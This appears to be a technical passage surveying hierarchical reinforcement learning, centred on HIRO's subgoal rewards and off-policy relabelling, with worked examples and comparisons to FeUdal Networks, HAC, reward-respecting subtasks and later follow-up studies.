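Nachum and colleagues presented HIRO (hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction) a year after FeUdal Networks, and it is the clearer modern example of reward hiding. Only the manager receives the task reward. The worker's only reward is the negative of its distance from the goal state the manager sets. The off-policy correction adjusts the manager's records of past experience and does not change the worker's reward.

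### A subgoal that shrinks as the agent moves

The agent is the ant, a simulated four-legged robot used in the navigation tasks. The worker sets the torques at the ant's joints. The manager's subgoal, g(t), specifies changes in the ant's position and posture. The position can change by up to 10 units along each horizontal axis and 0.5 in height, and the posture changes cover torso orientation and limb angles. The target is s(t) + g(t), where s(t) lists the current values of the same quantities.

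A subgoal of this kind needs updating as the ant moves. If the manager asks for 4 units east and the ant covers 1, only 3 remain. A fixed rule, which involves no learning, therefore recalculates the subgoal after every step:

g(t + 1) = s(t) + g(t) − s(t + 1)

The worker's reward is minus the length of the result:

r(t) = −| s(t) + g(t) − s(t + 1) |

The bars stand for straight-line distance, which takes no account of walls.

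For example, using only the two horizontal coordinates, an ant at (2, 1) with the subgoal (4, 4) has its target at (6, 5). If the ant moves one unit east, to (3, 1), the rule gives a new subgoal of (3, 4), whose length is 5, so the worker's reward is −5. Standing still would have earned about −5.7, and a step west about −6.4. Without the rule, the subgoal would still be (4, 4) when the ant reached (3, 1), so the target would also have moved one unit east, to (7, 5).

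The manager sets a new subgoal every ten steps. This matches the training schedule in the paper's appendix, where the manager gets one update for every ten environment steps. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) state the interval explicitly in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, a later analysis of HIRO.

The subgoal describes only the ant's own body, so in the task with the movable block, the manager cannot specify where the block should go. To get the block moved, it has to set a subgoal that the ant cannot reach without pushing the block. The worker then clears the path to the target, but its reward depends only on where its own body ended up.

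### Learning to walk before there is anything to gain

At the start of training the ant cannot walk, and the task reward does little to teach it how. In one task the reward is zero until the ant runs into an apple or a bomb, and in the others it can reward the ant for heading the wrong way. The distance to a subgoal gives the worker feedback on every movement, so it can learn which torques move the ant in which direction even from a subgoal that doesn't help with the task. Dayan and Hinton hid the task reward from workers for the same reason.

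Nachum and colleagues also wanted the worker's reward signal to be meaningful from the start of training. FeUdal Networks measures movement in a state representation that the manager is still learning, so early in training a direction may not correspond to anything useful. HIRO's subgoals refer to observed positions and angles, which keep the same meaning throughout training.

Nachum, Gu and colleagues present HIRO as a general method that needs no hand-made goals, but its goal space was a subset of the observation picked in advance, as they note in a follow-up, *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018). When they used the whole raw observation as the goal, the agent performed far worse than it had with horizontal coordinates, except in the simplest tasks. So the worker gets a useful early signal only if distance in the chosen quantities is a reasonable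 guide to progress.

Experiments with the option-critic architecture, a hierarchy whose lower-level policies learn from the task reward alone, provide some evidence of what happens without a subgoal reward. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions on the ant tasks, and none performed reasonably. They attributed this mainly to the difficulty of learning to walk from the task reward. The comparison is loose because option-critic differs from HIRO in other ways and they had to adapt it to continuous movements themselves.

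### Rewriting the manager's records

Both levels of HIRO learn from stored experience. Each trains on samples from its own replay buffer, which holds up to 200,000 entries, so the same experience can be used for many updates. This is called "off-policy" learning because earlier versions of the policy produced much of the experience. It needs far less interaction with the environment than learning only from fresh experience. HIRO learned its navigation tasks in a few million steps, which Nachum and colleagues equate to a few days of real time.

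The worker's old entries stay accurate because they record which state followed when the worker applied particular torques in a given state, and the physics of the simulation does not change. The manager's entries record which state the worker reached ten steps after receiving a subgoal. That depends on how the worker behaved at the time, so these entries can become outdated as its behavior changes.

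Suppose the cart from the earlier example has a goal interval of two steps. The manager asks for +4, and an untrained worker pushes backwards twice with a force of 0.5, which takes the cart from mark 0 to −1 and then to −2. The manager's entry implies that asking for +4 leads to mark −2. Once the worker learns to roll forward when the subgoal is positive, the entry is misleading, because the change in the worker's behavior makes the problem non-stationary for the manager.

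HIRO's correction replaces the subgoal in the old entry with one that would make the current worker do what the old worker did. It gives each candidate subgoal g̃ a score:

score(g̃) = −½ Σ | a(i) − μ( s(i), g̃(i) ) |²

Here a(i) is the recorded action at step i of the interval, and μ( s(i), g̃(i) ) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state under the candidate goal g̃(i), which the usual rule updates at each step. The closer the chosen actions are to the recorded ones, the higher the candidate's score and the more likely the current worker would have taken the recorded actions.

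Suppose the current worker pushes with a force equal to a quarter of the remaining distance, up to a maximum of 1. Under the original subgoal of +4, it would have pushed forward with full force both times, and the squared differences from the recorded pushes add up to 4.5. Under −2, the distance the cart actually moved, it would have pushed with −0.5 and then −0.25, giving a sum of about 0.06. Under −2.5, the pushes would have been −0.625 and −0.375, giving a sum of about 0.03. If these were the only candidates, HIRO would change the entry's subgoal to −2.5 and leave its states and task reward unchanged.

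HIRO compares ten candidate subgoals for each entry it corrects. One is the original subgoal, and another is the change of state that actually took place. It draws the other eight at random around that change, with a standard deviation of 5 units for the horizontal coordinates. Because HIRO chooses only from these ten, the corrected entry may still fit the current worker badly.

Nachum and colleagues tried other corrections, including the standard one, which keeps the original subgoal and weights each entry by the ratio of its actions' probability under the current worker to their probability under the old one. Over ten steps, this means multiplying ten ratios, and the weights varied so much that the method did not work well.

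Dayan and Hinton dealt with the same problem by letting a manager learn only when its workers had obeyed. HIRO's manager can also learn when its worker disobeys, because the correction finds a subgoal that fits what the worker did. Dayan and Hinton's 1993 design kept a manager from seeing how its workers carried out their orders. HIRO gives up part of this information hiding, because correcting an entry requires every action the worker took and the worker's current policy.

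The correction changes the manager's entries but not the worker's separate buffer, which keeps the subgoals the worker was actually given and the distances it achieved. The correction therefore gives the worker no information about why the manager chose (6, 5) as the ant's target.

### Four tasks for the ant

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks, each with episodes of up to 500 steps:

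- In Ant Gather, apples and bombs lie at random places. Each apple is worth 1 and each bomb −1. A bomb on the way to a subgoal costs the manager 1 and the worker nothing.
- In Ant Maze, the ant has to walk round a U-shaped corridor. The target varies during training, but the test is always to reach the far end.
- In Ant Push, the ant has to go round the movable block to the left and push it to the right, out of its path.
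- In Ant Fall, a chasm separates the ant from the target. The ant has to push a block into the chasm and walk across it.

In the last three tasks, the ant succeeds if it is within 5 units of the target at the final step. The table gives the average number of points in Ant Gather and the success rate in the other tasks. Each figure is for the best policy found in ten million steps of training, and is given as an average with standard error over ten runs with different random seeds.

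| System | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |
| HIRO with a learned map | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HIRO with FeUdal-style manager updates | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.56 ± 0.39 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| HIRO with a direction reward | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 0.16 ± 0.33 | 0.06 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.22 |
| All three changes together | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

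The lower four rows are the paper's stand-ins for FeUdal Networks. The original code was not public, so Nachum and colleagues rebuilt the method's main ideas inside HIRO, one at a time and then together. They left out the manager's dilated memory because their tasks did not require it. The results are good evidence that observed positions were better subgoals than a learned map for this robot, but weaker evidence about FeUdal Networks itself, which its designers had tuned for video games and trained by a different method.

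The results also do not settle whether a worker should receive the task reward. Nachum and colleagues do not list the worker's share of the task reward among the four main components of FeUdal Networks, and they do not mention it when describing the variants. As described, the comparison is between different kinds of subgoal, and the task reward is hidden from the worker in every row.

HIRO also beat SNN4HRL and VIME on the three navigation tasks, where neither succeeded more than 2% of the time. SNN4HRL first trains a set of varied movements and then a manager to choose among them. VIME is a flat agent with a bonus for exploring. In Ant Gather, SNN4HRL scored 1.92 and VIME scored 1.42, but HIRO's lead there is uncertain because its standard error is large.

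### Taking HIRO apart

Nachum and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the system. Without the correction, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but was clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

In another version, Nachum and colleagues trained the worker alone for two million steps on randomly drawn subgoals, then froze it and trained only the manager. Because the frozen worker doesn't change, the manager's records stay accurate and need no correction. This version beat the full system in Ant Gather, which suggests that the correction is imperfect. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks. The researchers explain that these tasks call for different movements at different stages, and a worker that keeps learning can adapt to each new part of the environment the ant reaches.

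HIRO's worker never receives task reward, but the task still shapes its skills. The manager learns which subgoals earn task reward, and its choices determine what the worker practises and in which states. The frozen worker had practised on random subgoals, so the task did not shape its skills in this way.

A third version gave the worker extra practice by relabelling its past experience with random subgoals. HIRO can calculate the reward for any subgoal from the states, so experience of pursuing one subgoal can in principle teach the worker about reaching another. Learning was faster at first but soon levelled off. Nachum and colleagues suspect this was because the worker had to learn to satisfy almost any subgoal, instead of just those its manager was likely to set. Dayan and Hinton had accepted a similar drawback when they made every worker learn every command.

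### Later tests of relabelling

The main rival to HIRO's correction is a simpler method from Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), a system by Levy and colleagues. It replaces the subgoal in a manager's record with the state that the worker actually reached, as if the manager had set that state as the subgoal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) object in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* that this label reflects the worker's past behaviour and may not fit the current worker. In their tests on an ant maze, learning was faster with either method than with no relabelling, and HIRO's method did better than HAC's. Their own refinement, which used a learned model of the environment to predict where the current worker would have gone, did only slightly better than HIRO's, and they concede that this part of their system had no significant effect.

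HAC's method also needs a task reward that does not depend on the route. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, give the example of two workers that reach the same place, one with a total reward of 1 and the other with 10. If the label is only the place reached, the two records look like the same decision with different results. This would happen often in Ant Gather, where the reward depends on what the ant walks into. HIRO looks for a subgoal that explains the actions along the route, so it can be used with rewards that depend on the route.

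Liu and Jing find a different fault in HIRO's correction. When it replaces a subgoal, the manager learns about the new subgoal but not directly about the one it chose. In their own system, which adapts HIRO's relabelling, only 27.9% of the relabelled training inputs kept the original subgoal. Their system adds a second update that evaluates the original.

They also switched relabelling on and off across many settings of this system. On a group of goal-reaching tasks named Reacher, 60 of 64 settings did better without it, and in one case success rose from 32% to 96%. On Ant Push and Ant Fall, relabelling helped or hurt depending on how much weight the second update had. With the weight they used for their main results, it helped in both tasks. This is consistent with the original ablation, where relabelling also mattered most in the two tasks with blocks. But the results suggest that relabelling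 suits some tasks and isn't needed in every feudal system.

### HIRO as a baseline

Researchers still use HIRO as a standard baseline and build on it. *SHIRO* (2022) describes the same division of rewards. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) adds a graph of the environment to HIRO and reports significantly better results on two ant mazes and Ant Gather.

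HIRO's scores in recent papers are much lower than the original ones. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, trained HIRO for five million steps with five seeds and got success rates of 79% in Ant Maze, 13% in Ant Push and 6% in Ant Fall. Their system keeps HIRO's rule for updating subgoals and its ten-step interval, but also rewards the manager for choosing subgoals with predictable outcomes. It reached 37% in Ant Fall and was only slightly ahead of HIRO in the other two. Liu and Jing's version of HIRO got 0% in Ant Push and 9.6% in Ant Fall after ten million steps, while their new system got 14% and 33%.

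Some of the gap comes from differences in measurement. The 2018 scores are for the best policy at any point in training, while Liu and Jing tested the final policy. Srivastava and Jerath stopped after half as many steps. Liu and Jing also used their own implementation, which they do not claim is an exact copy. Still, the choice of checkpoint alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 92% to 0%, which suggests that HIRO's success on the block tasks depends heavily on implementation details.

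The 2019 analysis raises a more basic doubt about what the hierarchy contributes. Nachum, Tang and colleagues trained an ordinary flat agent alongside HIRO, with 30% of its training data coming from HIRO's experience. It did about as well as HIRO on three of four ant tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. They concluded that most of HIRO's advantage lay in exploration, because once the hierarchy had taken the ant to useful places, a flat agent could learn from the results nearly as well.

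They then built a system with no manager. One policy learned from the task reward, and another learned to reach random goals. Every few steps the system chose between them, picking the task-reward policy 80% of the time. It matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Like HIRO's worker, the goal-reaching policy received no task reward, and its goals weren't chosen to help with the task. It was still useful on these tasks because pursuing a random goal for several steps moves the ant farther than random joint movements do.

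## What does the worker do when the goal is useless or harmful?

Under strict reward hiding, a worker pursues a useless or harmful subgoal exactly as it pursues a good one. This follows from the equation for its best policy. Let s be the state, g the subgoal and a the worker's action, and let s′ and g′ be the state and subgoal one step later. If the worker takes action a and then acts as well as possible, its expected return is

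Q(s, g, a) = average over s′ of [ rᴵ(s, g, s′) + γ max Q(s′, g′, a′) ]

The environment's dynamics determine how likely each s′ is, rᴵ is the subgoal reward, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The task reward does not appear in the equation, so doubling it, reversing its sign or setting it to zero would not change any Q-value or the worker's best policy, as long as the dynamics and the subgoals stayed the same.

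A worker can still learn to avoid hazards that change the dynamics, like the pit that stops the cart. Wayfarer, the Atari agent that trains its skills without the task reward, provides another example. Each skill is an option, which combines a way of behaving with a rule for stopping. Lintunen and Machado took two options from very early in training, when the agent had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and tested them in rooms that were new to it. Both avoided the deadly skulls there, probably because dying interrupts the movement that earns an option its reward.

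As in HIRO, the task reward can also affect the worker indirectly, through the subgoals the manager chooses. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*. Each option has its own reward, while a controller acts as the manager and learns from the task reward. The controller affects an option's learning only through the states in which the option is trained. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses the same setting and trains each option as if it would stay active for the rest of the episode. No update rewards an option for preventing a loss of task reward.

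### A bad destination or a bad route

Some subgoals do nothing for the task, and only the manager can correct this, by setting different ones. Other subgoals are worth reaching, but the worker takes a worse route than necessary, as when HIRO's ant runs into a bomb that its worker gets no reward for avoiding.

Suppose a worker can reach its subgoal in four steps by crossing three tiles that each lower the task reward by 1, or in eight steps by a detour that avoids them. The worker's only reward is 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, that reward is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, if it comes with the fourth move, and 0.9⁷, or about 0.478, if it comes with the eighth. The worker therefore takes the short route, which lowers the task reward by 3, and it would do the same if each tile lowered the task reward by 1,000.

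Suppose the worker also receives a share z of the task reward. On the short route, it crosses the tiles on its first three moves, so their discounted penalty is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the route is worth 0.729 − 2.71z. The detour is still worth 0.478, so it becomes the better choice once z exceeds about 0.093. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay matters less to the worker, and a share of about 0.013 is enough.

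A larger share can cause a different problem. If something blocked the detour, a worker with z above about 0.27 would not go to the subgoal, because the short route would be worth less than zero and standing still would be worth exactly zero. Standing still is the right choice if nothing of value lies beyond the subgoal. If a task reward of 10 lies just beyond it, the worker should cross the tiles, but a worker whose reward ends at the subgoal cannot learn that.

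### Two rooms and a field of penalties

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar choice of routes. The agent starts in one of two rooms joined by a single hallway square, and the goal is in the other room. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step in a field between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1, and all other steps give 0. The best path goes around the field and reaches the goal on the eighteenth move. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

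The researchers compared two options for getting to the hallway. The shortest-path option learned from a penalty of 1 for every step, wherever the step led, so it went straight through the field. The reward-respecting option learned from the task reward plus a bonus for stopping at the hallway, so it went around the field.

They then made each option available to a planner, a procedure that uses a model of the environment to work out the value of each state. In its basic form, the planner takes one state at a time and updates its value V(s):

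V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

Here o can be any of the four single moves or the option. The term r(s, o) is the discounted reward the agent collects until o stops, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that o stops in s′, discounted for the time taken.

An option helps the planner only in states where it has the highest value. The shortest-path option never has the highest value from the start square. The agent can earn at most 1, and only after crossing the field, so discounting shrinks the reward more than it shrinks the penalties. Even one penalty would make the total negative, and the planner can do better by keeping the agent out of the field.

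The planner eventually found the best policy with either option and with single moves alone. Compared with single moves alone, it was much faster with the reward-respecting option and slower with the shortest-path option. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the shortest-path option may have slowed planning because it was rarely part of a good path and because each update took longer with five choices to consider instead of four. The reward-respecting option added the same extra work, so the longer updates cannot explain the difference between the two options.

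The experiment tests how useful an option is to a planner, not how a manager and a worker learn together. The planner could always ignore a bad option and use single moves instead. A feudal manager cannot choose single moves, so it can keep the agent out of the field only by setting a different subgoal.

### Keeping the task reward and adding a bonus

In a reward-respecting subtask, the option receives the full task reward at every step until it stops. It then receives a stopping value, which depends on where it stopped:

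stopping value = v(s) + (w̄ − w) x(s)

The first term, v(s), is the current estimate of the state's value for the main task. The rest is a bonus for stopping where a chosen feature is present. Here x(s) is the feature's strength, w is its current weight in the estimate, and w̄ is a more optimistic weight that the designer sets. In the two-room grid, w̄ is 1 and the feature is 1 at the hallway and 0 elsewhere, so stopping at the hallway is worth 1 in total, even before the planner has learned that the hallway leads anywhere.

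Including v(s) handles the blocked detour. If the estimate already reflects a reward of 10 beyond the tiles, getting there is worth losing 3. The bonus is also necessary, because without it the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task and the option would add little.

An option that learns this way doesn't always go to its destination. From squares in the second room near the hallway, the learned option goes back to the hallway to collect the bonus, but from squares close to the goal, it goes straight to the goal. A worker under strict reward hiding would go back to the hallway in both cases.

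The worker's route depends on the size of the bonus. In the tile example, suppose the worker receives the whole task reward plus a bonus B on arrival. The detour is better only while B is below about 10.8. Above that, the bonus outweighs the tiles, and the worker crosses them as if it had no access to the task reward. Sutton and colleagues found the same effect when they varied w̄ in the two-room grid. With w̄ at 100, the option took the shortest path through the field again. At 10, it behaved somewhere in between and still helped the planner. At 0.1, planning was fastest at first but fell behind later.

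### More rooms and later work

Sutton and colleagues also tried a larger grid with four rooms, four hallways and unreliable movement. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other directions with probability 1/9. This grid also had an area of penalties, and some of the reward-respecting options took long detours to avoid it.

Sutton and colleagues compared four kinds of option. Reward-respecting options gave the fastest planning, and shortest-path options came second. Eigenoptions, which ignore the task reward and learn to move the agent in directions derived from how the environment's states connect, came third. Options from the option-critic architecture came last, even though they learn from the task reward alone. The researchers attribute this to poor learning in states the agent rarely visited, where some of these options behaved almost at random.

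The two-room result did not fully carry over. Planning with eigenoptions, which ignored the task reward, was at first faster than planning with single moves alone. Single moves later caught up and ended slightly ahead of every kind of option, though Sutton and colleagues caution that this lead may not be significant.

In a follow-up from the same research group, *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) made eigenoptions sensitive to the task reward. Ordinary eigenoptions rely on a measure of how closely two states connect, which gives less weight to routes with more steps. Tse and colleagues replaced the number of steps with the reward collected along the route. In their grids, an ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and a step onto a red tile gives −20, so one red tile lowers a route's weight as much as twenty ordinary steps.

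The reward-aware options kept the agent off the red tiles better, but visited slightly fewer states in the same time because the agent sometimes had to detour. An agent that combined them with Q-learning also earned much more reward than one using ordinary eigenoptions. Tse and colleagues explain that the ordinary options could lead the agent to the goal over the red tiles, and Q-learning then learned this low-reward path first. In grids without red tiles, the two kinds of option behaved almost identically, as a theorem in the paper predicts.

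These tests used only small grids, in which the agent could keep a separate entry for every state. The reward-aware measure can also be reused for a new task only if the change affects rewards at the end of an episode, while the ordinary measure stays valid whichever rewards change. In the tile example, the worker's skill does not depend on the penalty for crossing the tiles. The worker therefore crosses them despite the penalty, but its skill needs no retraining when the penalty changes.

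### Can the manager steer the worker round the harm?

A defender of reward hiding can reply that the manager does receive the penalty. It records a loss of 3 for the short route and can learn to set subgoals along the detour instead. Suppose a waypoint halfway along the detour is four steps from the start and four from the original subgoal, with no penalty tiles on the shortest path to or from it. If the manager sets the waypoint first and the original subgoal second, the worker takes the detour and avoids the penalty without ever receiving any task reward.

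In experiments by Henaff and colleagues, a manager does something similar with time. In their small game TreasureDash, the agent has 40 steps. Pieces of gold to the right are worth 1 each, and a staircase on the left is worth 20 and ends the episode. An option that learns only to collect gold keeps going right and earns 20 points by the end. The manager chooses an option and how long to run it. It learned to run the gold option for 16 steps, which collects eight pieces and leaves just enough time to reach the stairs, for a total of 28 points.

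In ZombieHorde, another of their games, one option earns reward for raising the score, mostly by fighting, and another for regaining health. The agent loses health over time under the fighting option, and the controller tends to run it for shorter periods than the healing option. Henaff and colleagues suggest this is because too much fighting can kill the agent, while too much healing only wastes turns.

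Wayfarer provides evidence on a larger scale. After 100 million frames on its ten Atari games, the agent's median score was about 2.5 times that of a version without options. The average score was only 1.2 times as high, so the benefit varied a lot between games. In a run of Montezuma's Revenge, the network that learns from the task reward relied heavily on options in newly discovered rooms and switched to single moves as the rooms became familiar. Because this network could bypass its options, like Sutton's planner, the results do not show that a strictly feudal manager would do as well.

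Options can also be skilled but useless for the task. In Pitfall!, a fifth of the way through training, Wayfarer had one option that crossed a deadly puddle and another that jumped over holes and climbed out when it fell in, but the agent never got a positive score in that game.

The manager's remedy works only if its subgoals are fine enough. If each subgoal is a whole region, as in Dayan and Hinton's maze, and the tiles and the detour are both inside one region, the manager has no command that distinguishes the two routes. Long goal intervals cause a milder problem. With an interval of ten steps, the worker reaches the waypoint in four steps and then waits for six, so the trip takes 14 steps instead of eight.

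Rare harm is harder for the manager to learn about. Suppose crossing the tiles normally carries no penalty but causes a disaster once in a thousand crossings. After 500 crossings, there is a 61% chance that no disaster has happened, and until one does, the manager has no evidence that it should avoid the tiles. A worker with a share of the task reward would also lack this evidence before the first disaster. Afterward, the worker's record would link the loss to the step that caused it, whereas the manager's record links the loss only to a subgoal, which the worker may have taken many steps to pursue.

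If the manager has stopped learning, perhaps because the designer fixed its policy after training, its subgoals stay the same when new penalties appear. Suppose the three tiles had no penalty during training but have a penalty of 1 each afterwards. A worker under strict reward hiding would keep crossing them even if it were still learning, because its reward has not changed. A worker that was still learning and received more than 9.3% of the task reward would eventually switch to the detour.

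Even a manager that is still learning can misjudge its options for a long time. Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, studied an agent that discovered a new option every 1,000 steps and estimated each one's value as it went along. In a grid of nine rooms, this agent did better in most runs than a version that used options only for exploration, but much worse in a few. In one bad run, the agent came close to the goal early on, but each time another option moved it away before it had made enough random moves to find the goal. Kotamreddy and Machado point out that a wrongly chosen option does more damage than a wrongly chosen move because it lasts longer.

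### Choosing subgoals by their effect on the task

A manager could also avoid useless subgoals by working out which ones the final goal depends on. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* for games in which an agent gathers materials and crafts tools. In their introductory example, a craftsman needs both wood and stone to make a pickaxe, and only the pickaxe earns task reward.

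The agent first learns to achieve the subgoals that have no requirements, such as getting stone. It then achieves selected subgoals on purpose and acts at random to find out what has become possible. From this experience it builds a graph of which subgoals depend on which others. One of the rules for deciding which subgoal to explore next ranks each candidate by its expected causal effect on the final goal:

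effect = E[ final goal | do(subgoal = 1) ] − E[ final goal | do(subgoal = 0) ]

Here E is the expected value, and the final goal counts as 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 if not. The do notation means forcing the subgoal to hold or not to hold, whatever the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose random play finds wood in 40% of episodes, and an agent with both materials always makes the pickaxe. Forcing the agent to have stone then leads to a pickaxe in 40% of episodes, and denying it stone leads to none, so the effect of stone is 0.4. Picking a flower makes no difference to the pickaxe, so its effect is zero and it goes to the bottom of the list.

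This can save much training. Khorasani and colleagues proved that if n subgoals form a tree with b branches at each point, the training needed to explore them in random order grows at least as fast as n²b. With their ranking, it grows no faster than b(log n)². The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent identifies the causal links correctly.

In 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of the video game, the method found an average of 6.3 links that did not exist and missed 6.0 that did. An earlier causal method found 15.6 false links and missed 4.2 real ones. A false link can make a useless subgoal look necessary. Despite these errors, the new system learned faster than several earlier ones, including HAC. A version that explored subgoals in random order also beat the earlier systems, so ranking the subgoals accounts for only part of the improvement.

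The method needs the environment to be described as separate variables, such as the number of stones the agent is carrying. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier causal methods for needing such prior knowledge. Its own method finds subgoals by measuring how much the agent's behaviour affects the environment. This requires less from the designer, but an action can have a large effect on the environment without helping the task.

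Causal ranking helps the manager choose a subgoal but does not affect how the worker reaches it. Khorasani and colleagues' lower-level policies receive a reward of 1 for achieving a subgoal by any route. Their version of 2D-Minecraft gives task reward only for the final goal, so no route in their tests carried a penalty. If the way to the stone led over the three tiles, the ranking would still favour getting stone, because the pickaxe requires it, and the worker would still cross the tiles.

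## What does the worker do when the goal cannot be reached?

The worker's behavior depends on the form of the subgoal reward. If the worker is rewarded only for reaching the subgoal, it learns nothing from an unreachable one, because every failed attempt earns the same reward. If the reward depends on distance to the subgoal, as in HIRO, the worker goes to the nearest point it can reach and stays there.

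### Pressing against a wall

Suppose a worker starts at (0, 0) and its manager sets the subgoal (6, 0), six units east. A wall runs north to south just beyond x = 3, and its nearest opening is at y = 5. The worker moves one unit north, south, east or west per step, and the goal interval is ten steps. The route through the opening takes 16 steps, so the worker cannot reach the subgoal in time.

The table compares three ways of using the ten steps. After each step, the distance reward is minus the straight-line distance to the subgoal. The arrival reward is −1 for each step that does not end at the subgoal.

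| Route | Position after ten steps | Distance reward | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| East to the wall, then press against it | (3, 0) | −33 | −10 |
| North to the row of the opening, then east through it | (5, 5) | −64 | −10 |
| East to the wall, north along it and through the opening | (4, 4) | −44 | −10 |

A worker trained on distance therefore presses against the wall. It collects −5, −4 and −3 on the way there and −3 for each of the remaining seven steps. Heading for the opening would take it farther from the subgoal at first, and the interval would end before the detour made up for the lost reward. More training would not change this, because pressing already earns the most reward possible in that interval. With an interval of 18 steps or more, the worker would do better to take the full detour, which earns about −55, while pressing earns −57 or less.

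Under the arrival reward, all three routes earn the same, so what the worker does depends on chance and on what it has learned from other subgoals. Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which uses a reward of this kind, makes some use of the failure by copying the experience and treating a state the worker did reach as if it had been the subgoal. A worker that ended at (3, 0) can learn from the copy how to reach (3, 0), but it learns nothing about reaching (6, 0).

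Pressing against the wall can be harmless. If the manager's aim is a coin at (3, 0), the subgoal (6, 0) works as well as the coin's own position. But if the task requires the agent to get past the wall, repeating the subgoal does not help. The way round from (3, 0) still takes 13 steps, and over another ten steps the worker's total penalty is 30 if it keeps pressing and about 40 if it sets out for the opening.

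### Why managers set such subgoals

Early in training, the worker can reach hardly any subgoals. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the manager then cannot distinguish failures caused by a poor choice of subgoal from failures caused by the worker's inability to reach it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a second credit-assignment problem, across levels, in addition to the usual one across time.

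The worker's ability also keeps changing as it learns. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), who introduced HAC in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, add that the worker varies its actions randomly to explore. When the worker misses a subgoal, therefore, the subgoal may be impossible, the worker may not have learned to reach it yet, or a random action may have spoiled a good attempt.

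*NFTR* (2026) finds the opposite error in managers that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. They overvalue subgoals on routes that succeeded by chance, because a lucky success in the records gets the same credit as one that the worker could repeat.

A manager rewarded for choosing safe places can still choose a subgoal like (6, 0). *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a manager may pick a safe place behind an obstacle, so the worker has to take a long detour to reach it.

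### Early repairs: penalties and limits

Dayan and Hinton's managers had to learn from experience which commands were impossible. Between 2017 and 2020, designers of deep-learning systems looked for ways to teach managers this faster.

HAC's designers had a particular need for this, because their system relabels each missed subgoal as the state the worker reached. In the wall example, the records would show that (3, 0) is reachable, but no record would show that (6, 0) is not. The manager's estimate for (6, 0) could then be far too high. Levy and colleagues therefore added subgoal testing:

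1. The system turns 30% of the manager's subgoals into tests. During a test, the worker follows its current policy exactly, without random variation.
2. If the worker misses the subgoal within H steps, the manager receives an extra record that keeps the original subgoal and gives it a reward of −H.
3. The discount factor in this record is zero, so later rewards cannot soften the penalty.

In the two-level robot experiments, the penalty for a failed test, H, was generally between 20 and 30. This is heavy compared with the 1 that the manager otherwise loses for each subgoal it sets before reaching the task's goal. If even a perfect worker could not reach a subgoal in time, penalties are the only evidence about that subgoal, and its estimated value falls to −H. If the worker sometimes reaches it while exploring, the penalties are averaged with better results. For example, nine records worth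 −3 and one failed test worth −20 average −4.7. The manager then favours subgoals the worker can reach now without ruling out those it may reach later.

Levy and colleagues tested HAC in grid worlds and on four simulated robot tasks: a pendulum, a robot arm and two tasks for an ant. Two-level HAC clearly beat HIRO on the three robot tasks where they compared the methods. When they removed subgoal testing from three-level agents, the managers always learned to set unrealistic subgoals, and the estimated values of those subgoals were high.

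A manager need not wait for failures if it can estimate in advance what is within reach. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HRAC that steers the manager towards subgoals reachable within the k steps of the goal interval. Straight-line distance cannot set this limit, since (6, 0) is only six units from the start but 16 steps away. HRAC instead looks at the routes the agent has actually travelled. If it ever got from one place to another within k steps, the system marks the two places as adjacent. A neural network learns to predict these marks, and the manager's training objective then includes a penalty:

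penalty = η max( d/k − 1, 0 )

Here d is the smallest number of steps needed to reach the subgoal and η is the weight of the penalty. With exact distances and k at 10, the subgoal (6, 0) would have a penalty of 0.6η. The opening at (3, 5) is eight steps away and has no penalty. From there, (6, 0) is another eight steps away, so the manager can get the agent past the wall with two reachable subgoals.

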